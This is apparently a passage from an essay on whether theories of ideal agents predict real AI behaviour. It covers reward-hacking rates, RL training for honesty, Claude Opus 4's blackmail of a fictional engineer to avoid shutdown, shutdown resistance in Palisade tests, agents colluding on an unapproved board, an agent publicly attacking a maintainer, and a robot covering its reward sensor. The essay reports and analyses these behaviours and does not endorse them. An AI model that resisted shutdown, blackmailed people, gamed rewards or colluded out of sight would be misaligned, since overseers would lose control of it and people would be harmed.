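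Recent flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's results, although we might expect more capable models to cheat more often because they can find more ways to do it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, which is compatible with cheating less often. Some of the improvement might also be due to models hiding their cheating better or recognising tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

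### Rewarding better behaviour

Developers can also change the rate by changing what they reward. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment at OpenAI that used RL to strengthen honesty, openness to correction, concern for human welfare and several similar traits. The researchers wrote realistic conversations in which uncertainty, pressure or a competing incentive makes a trait hard to maintain. For example, a user might want the model to overstate a scientific conclusion.

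They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary RL data and trained a model on the mixture. For comparison, they trained another model from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. The first model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered reward hacking, deception, harmful advice and other failures. If the extra material had made no difference, we would expect the first model to do better on about half of them. The 53 results aren't independent, because a more honest model will probably do better on several tests at once, but the improvement was clearly broad.

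Two further experiments tested how far the effect would spread. Training on health conversations alone improved results outside health, including those on reward hacking and deception. Jagadeesh and colleagues say this initially surprised them. Training on everything except health and science still improved the model's answers on health.

The improvement also held up under some pressure. Prompts to adopt a harmful character affected the model less than the comparison model, while prompts for helpful behaviour worked equally well on both. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned two models on inaccurate medical advice. Bad behaviour spread to other subjects much less in the model with beneficial-trait training. But the other model had received no RL at all, so Jagadeesh and colleagues can't yet tell how much of the resistance came from the traits and how much from RL in general.

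These are a developer's results for its own models, and the reward was still a proxy because graders judged the traits. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that RL itself pushes systems towards cheating. RL can strengthen honesty or deception, depending on which scores higher in training and what the model learns from the difference.

### A different cause for the same behaviour

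A system can also behave as a theory predicts, but for a different reason than the one the theory gives. Claude Opus 4's blackmail of a fictional engineer looked like strong evidence that agents with goals resist shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later investigated where the behaviour had come from.

Anthropic had considered two explanations for the bad behaviour. The first was that later training had accidentally rewarded it. The second was that it came from the pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text, and that later training had failed to suppress it. In its summary of *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic concludes that the second explanation largely accounts for the behaviour. At the time, nearly all of the company's alignment training was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. When the researchers ran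 a smaller version of this training on a smaller model, the rate of misaligned actions fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

Better training removed the behaviour from that test. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored 0%, according to a summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026). Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training a model on examples of good responses reduced its blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and to 3% when the responses included the ethical reasoning behind them. Training on 3 million word-pieces of conversations in which the model advised people facing dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million word-pieces of material that imitated the test.

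The pretrained model may plausibly have resorted to blackmail because it was imitating stories about AI that resists shutdown. If so, the blackmail is poor evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis, since a model could copy such a character without working out that survival would help it achieve anything. But people also write about how to get what they want and what might stop them, and the model could have learned to reason this way and applied it to its own shutdown. Tracing the behaviour to pretraining doesn't settle which of these happened.

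The remedy depends on the cause. If faulty rewards had caused the blackmail, developers would need to correct the rewards. If it came from stories, they could add other material about how an AI behaves. If it came from reasoning about means and ends, removing the stories would not help much, because the model could still infer that it can't finish a task after shutdown.

A score of 0% on a well-known test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because developers have had a year to train against that kind of scenario. Anthropic (2026) looked for further failures that summer in simulations with models from six developers, including newer versions of Claude, and found misaligned behaviour. It also cited a real incident in which a volunteer maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind.

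### Systems that read first

In 2014 Muehlhauser and Hibbard wrote about exploratory engineering, and in 2015 Alexander wrote about broad categories of minds. Their typical agent starts with a goal or a reward signal and learns about the world in order to serve it. They were not thinking of systems like language models, which are pretrained on human text and learn about nearly every human motive from it before reward starts to shape what they do.

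This order has effects that nobody would predict by treating the model as a reward maximiser. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe earlier work on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated settings. If AIXI were rewarded for insecure code, it would write insecure code, but that reward would give it no reason to offer harmful medical advice. A model trained on human text may have learned that people who do one kind of harm are more likely to do others. Training it to write bad code could then strengthen a whole character instead of a single habit. The health experiment may be the same effect in reverse.

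Eric Drexler, whose term Muehlhauser and Hibbard had borrowed, gave a different reason to question the class. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, with no single agent pursuing goals of its own. One service might translate documents, another design circuits, and a third test the designs. Each would have a limited task, budget and amount of time. Developing new AI is also a collection of tasks, such as proposing network designs and measuring their performance, so services could speed up AI research without anyone building a general agent to direct it. On this view, people could have superhuman performance at any task they chose without needing the kind of agent described by theorems about maximising one utility function.

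The usual reply is that people will want agents anyway. The writer gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that can act will be more useful than one that only advises, and that choosing its own actions helps it learn. Since then, developers have built general models and sold them as agents, which supports gwern's forecast. But most of these agents still work on a limited task for a limited time, as Drexler's services would.

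AI systems given separate tasks may still communicate with one another. Faisal recounts that before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved board. Drexler had thought designers could prevent collusion, partly by using systems that differed from one another. The incident shows that designers have to engineer the separation he had in mind, but it doesn't refute him, because the agents all came from one company.

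The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more general doubt in *Realism about rationality* (2018). He was sceptical of an assumption he had noticed among many people working on AI safety, that some simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general, including one ideal way to weigh evidence and one ideal way to decide. Momentum can be defined in a short equation that applies to every object. Evolutionary fitness is also a real and useful concept, but it depends on so many details of an animal and its surroundings that no short equation can be used to calculate a particular animal's fitness. If intelligence is more like fitness, a theory of ideal agents may leave out most of what determines how a real system behaves.

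Even so, theories about fitness make some successful predictions about large classes. The biologist Ronald Fisher explained why so many species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, each has more offspring on average, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren, and males become less scarce. The argument doesn't depend on the details of a species' anatomy. It fails for some wasps, in which brothers compete with one another to mate with their sisters, but biologists can predict this exception because they know which assumption it breaks. A good theory of AI classes might likewise offer a prediction that holds for many designs and a clear account of when it won't.

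In early 2022, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt gave a more modest defence of reasoning about ideal optimisers. His essay *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* treats it as one guide to future machine learning, alongside current systems and human beings. Current systems are the most obvious guide, but Steinhardt expected larger models to behave in qualitatively new ways, which would make extrapolation unreliable. Humans are intelligent, but we learned under very different conditions. Asking what a perfect optimiser would do can draw attention to a failure before any system can produce it. Steinhardt did not expect these thought experiments to get the details right, and he wanted forecasters to combine them with other guides.

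A model pretrained to predict human writing perfectly, for example, would repeat common misconceptions, because people write them down. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models with questions that many people answer wrongly, and found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. The thought experiment had identified a real tendency, but nobody could have predicted from it how much later training on human ratings would reduce that tendency.

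### Omohundro's paper as a forecast

Armstrong and colleagues assessed five famous predictions about AI, including those in Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives of advanced systems, and looked for the hidden assumptions behind each. They defined a prediction as any statement about future AI that could turn out to be false.

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a machine could never match the human mind, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true sentence it can't prove, and a person can see that the sentence is true. Lucas applied this result about formal systems to programs on real computers, which are a different class. Armstrong and colleagues found that he had assumed, without saying so, that such a program behaves as if everything it could prove were instantly available to it. A real program might behave much more like a person, who makes mistakes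 and copes with contradictions.

They found Omohundro's predictions about general AI "much better as warning for what could happen" than as statements of what must happen. They also thought his paper did very well as an idealised, simplified model that others could base predictions on.

Later evidence fits this judgement. Several leading models resisted shutdown in Palisade's experiments, and a good warning should lead people to check for such behaviour. But how often they resisted varied greatly with the model and the instructions, so a flat prediction that such systems will resist would often have been wrong.

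Armstrong and colleagues observe that exposing a hidden assumption usually weakens a prediction, because the prediction no longer applies to futures in which the assumption is false. The narrower prediction is more likely to be true. For example, once its assumptions are stated, Omohundro's claim that advanced systems will protect themselves covers only systems that pursue some outcome, can foresee shutdown and don't value anything enough to accept shutdown for its sake. This claim is easier to defend, but anyone applying it to a real system must first find out whether the system meets all three conditions.

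### Multiplying the links

To infer something about a real system from its class, we need a definition of the class, a derivation from that definition, a claim that the system belongs to the class, and a claim about strength. Suppose a company is about to release a cleaning robot controlled by a language model, and we want to know whether the robot will cover its dirt sensor to get more reward. The probabilities below are invented, and each is conditional on the steps above it being correct.

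| Step | Probability of this step | Probability of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of a reward maximiser is clear | 90% | 90% |
| The argument that such agents tamper is sound | 90% | 81% |
| This robot chooses its actions for reward | 60% | 48.6% |
| The tendency is strong enough to appear in its work | 50% | 24.3% |

Each step is at least as likely to be true as false, but the conclusion has only about a one-in-four chance of being true by this route. Judging by the table, more research would help most on the third step. A perfect proof would raise the second step to 100% but the conclusion only to 27%. Evidence about how the robot makes decisions could raise the third step to 90% and the conclusion to about 36%, or it could lower both.

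Calculations like this can also mislead. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At a 50% chance for each, his overall chance was about 2%, but he won. One problem is that a candidate who has survived four stages is probably much stronger than he first appeared, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be higher. Yudkowsky has called this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". In our example, if we learned that the robot does choose its actions for reward, we might also have to raise our estimate of how strong the tendency is.

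Another problem is that the same result can come about in other ways. The robot might cover its sensor because training happened to strengthen that habit, even if it has no interest in reward. It might also imitate machines it has read about. Suppose these two routes have probabilities of 20% and 10%, and all three routes are independent. The probability that at least one of them leads to tampering is then

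1 − (0.757 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 45.5%

Here 0.757 is the probability that the first route fails. The total is nearly twice the 24.3% we started with, so rejecting the argument about reward maximisers is not enough to show that the robot is safe.

The routes may not be independent, however. Suppose the 50% in the last row of the table depends entirely on whether the robot's arm can reach the sensor, and the other two routes require this too. If the arm can reach it, the three routes have probabilities of 48.6%, 40% and 20%. The total is now

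0.5 × [1 − (0.514 × 0.6 × 0.8)] ≈ 37.7%

It can never exceed 50%, however many more routes we think of.

If the robot does cover its sensor, we still won't know why. On these figures, there would be about a 65% chance (24.3 divided by 37.7) that the argument about reward maximisers applied to it, and a 35% chance that only habit or imitation was responsible. The company may need to know the cause before it can retrain the robot. But whatever the cause, it could prevent the problem by mounting the sensor where the arm can't reach.
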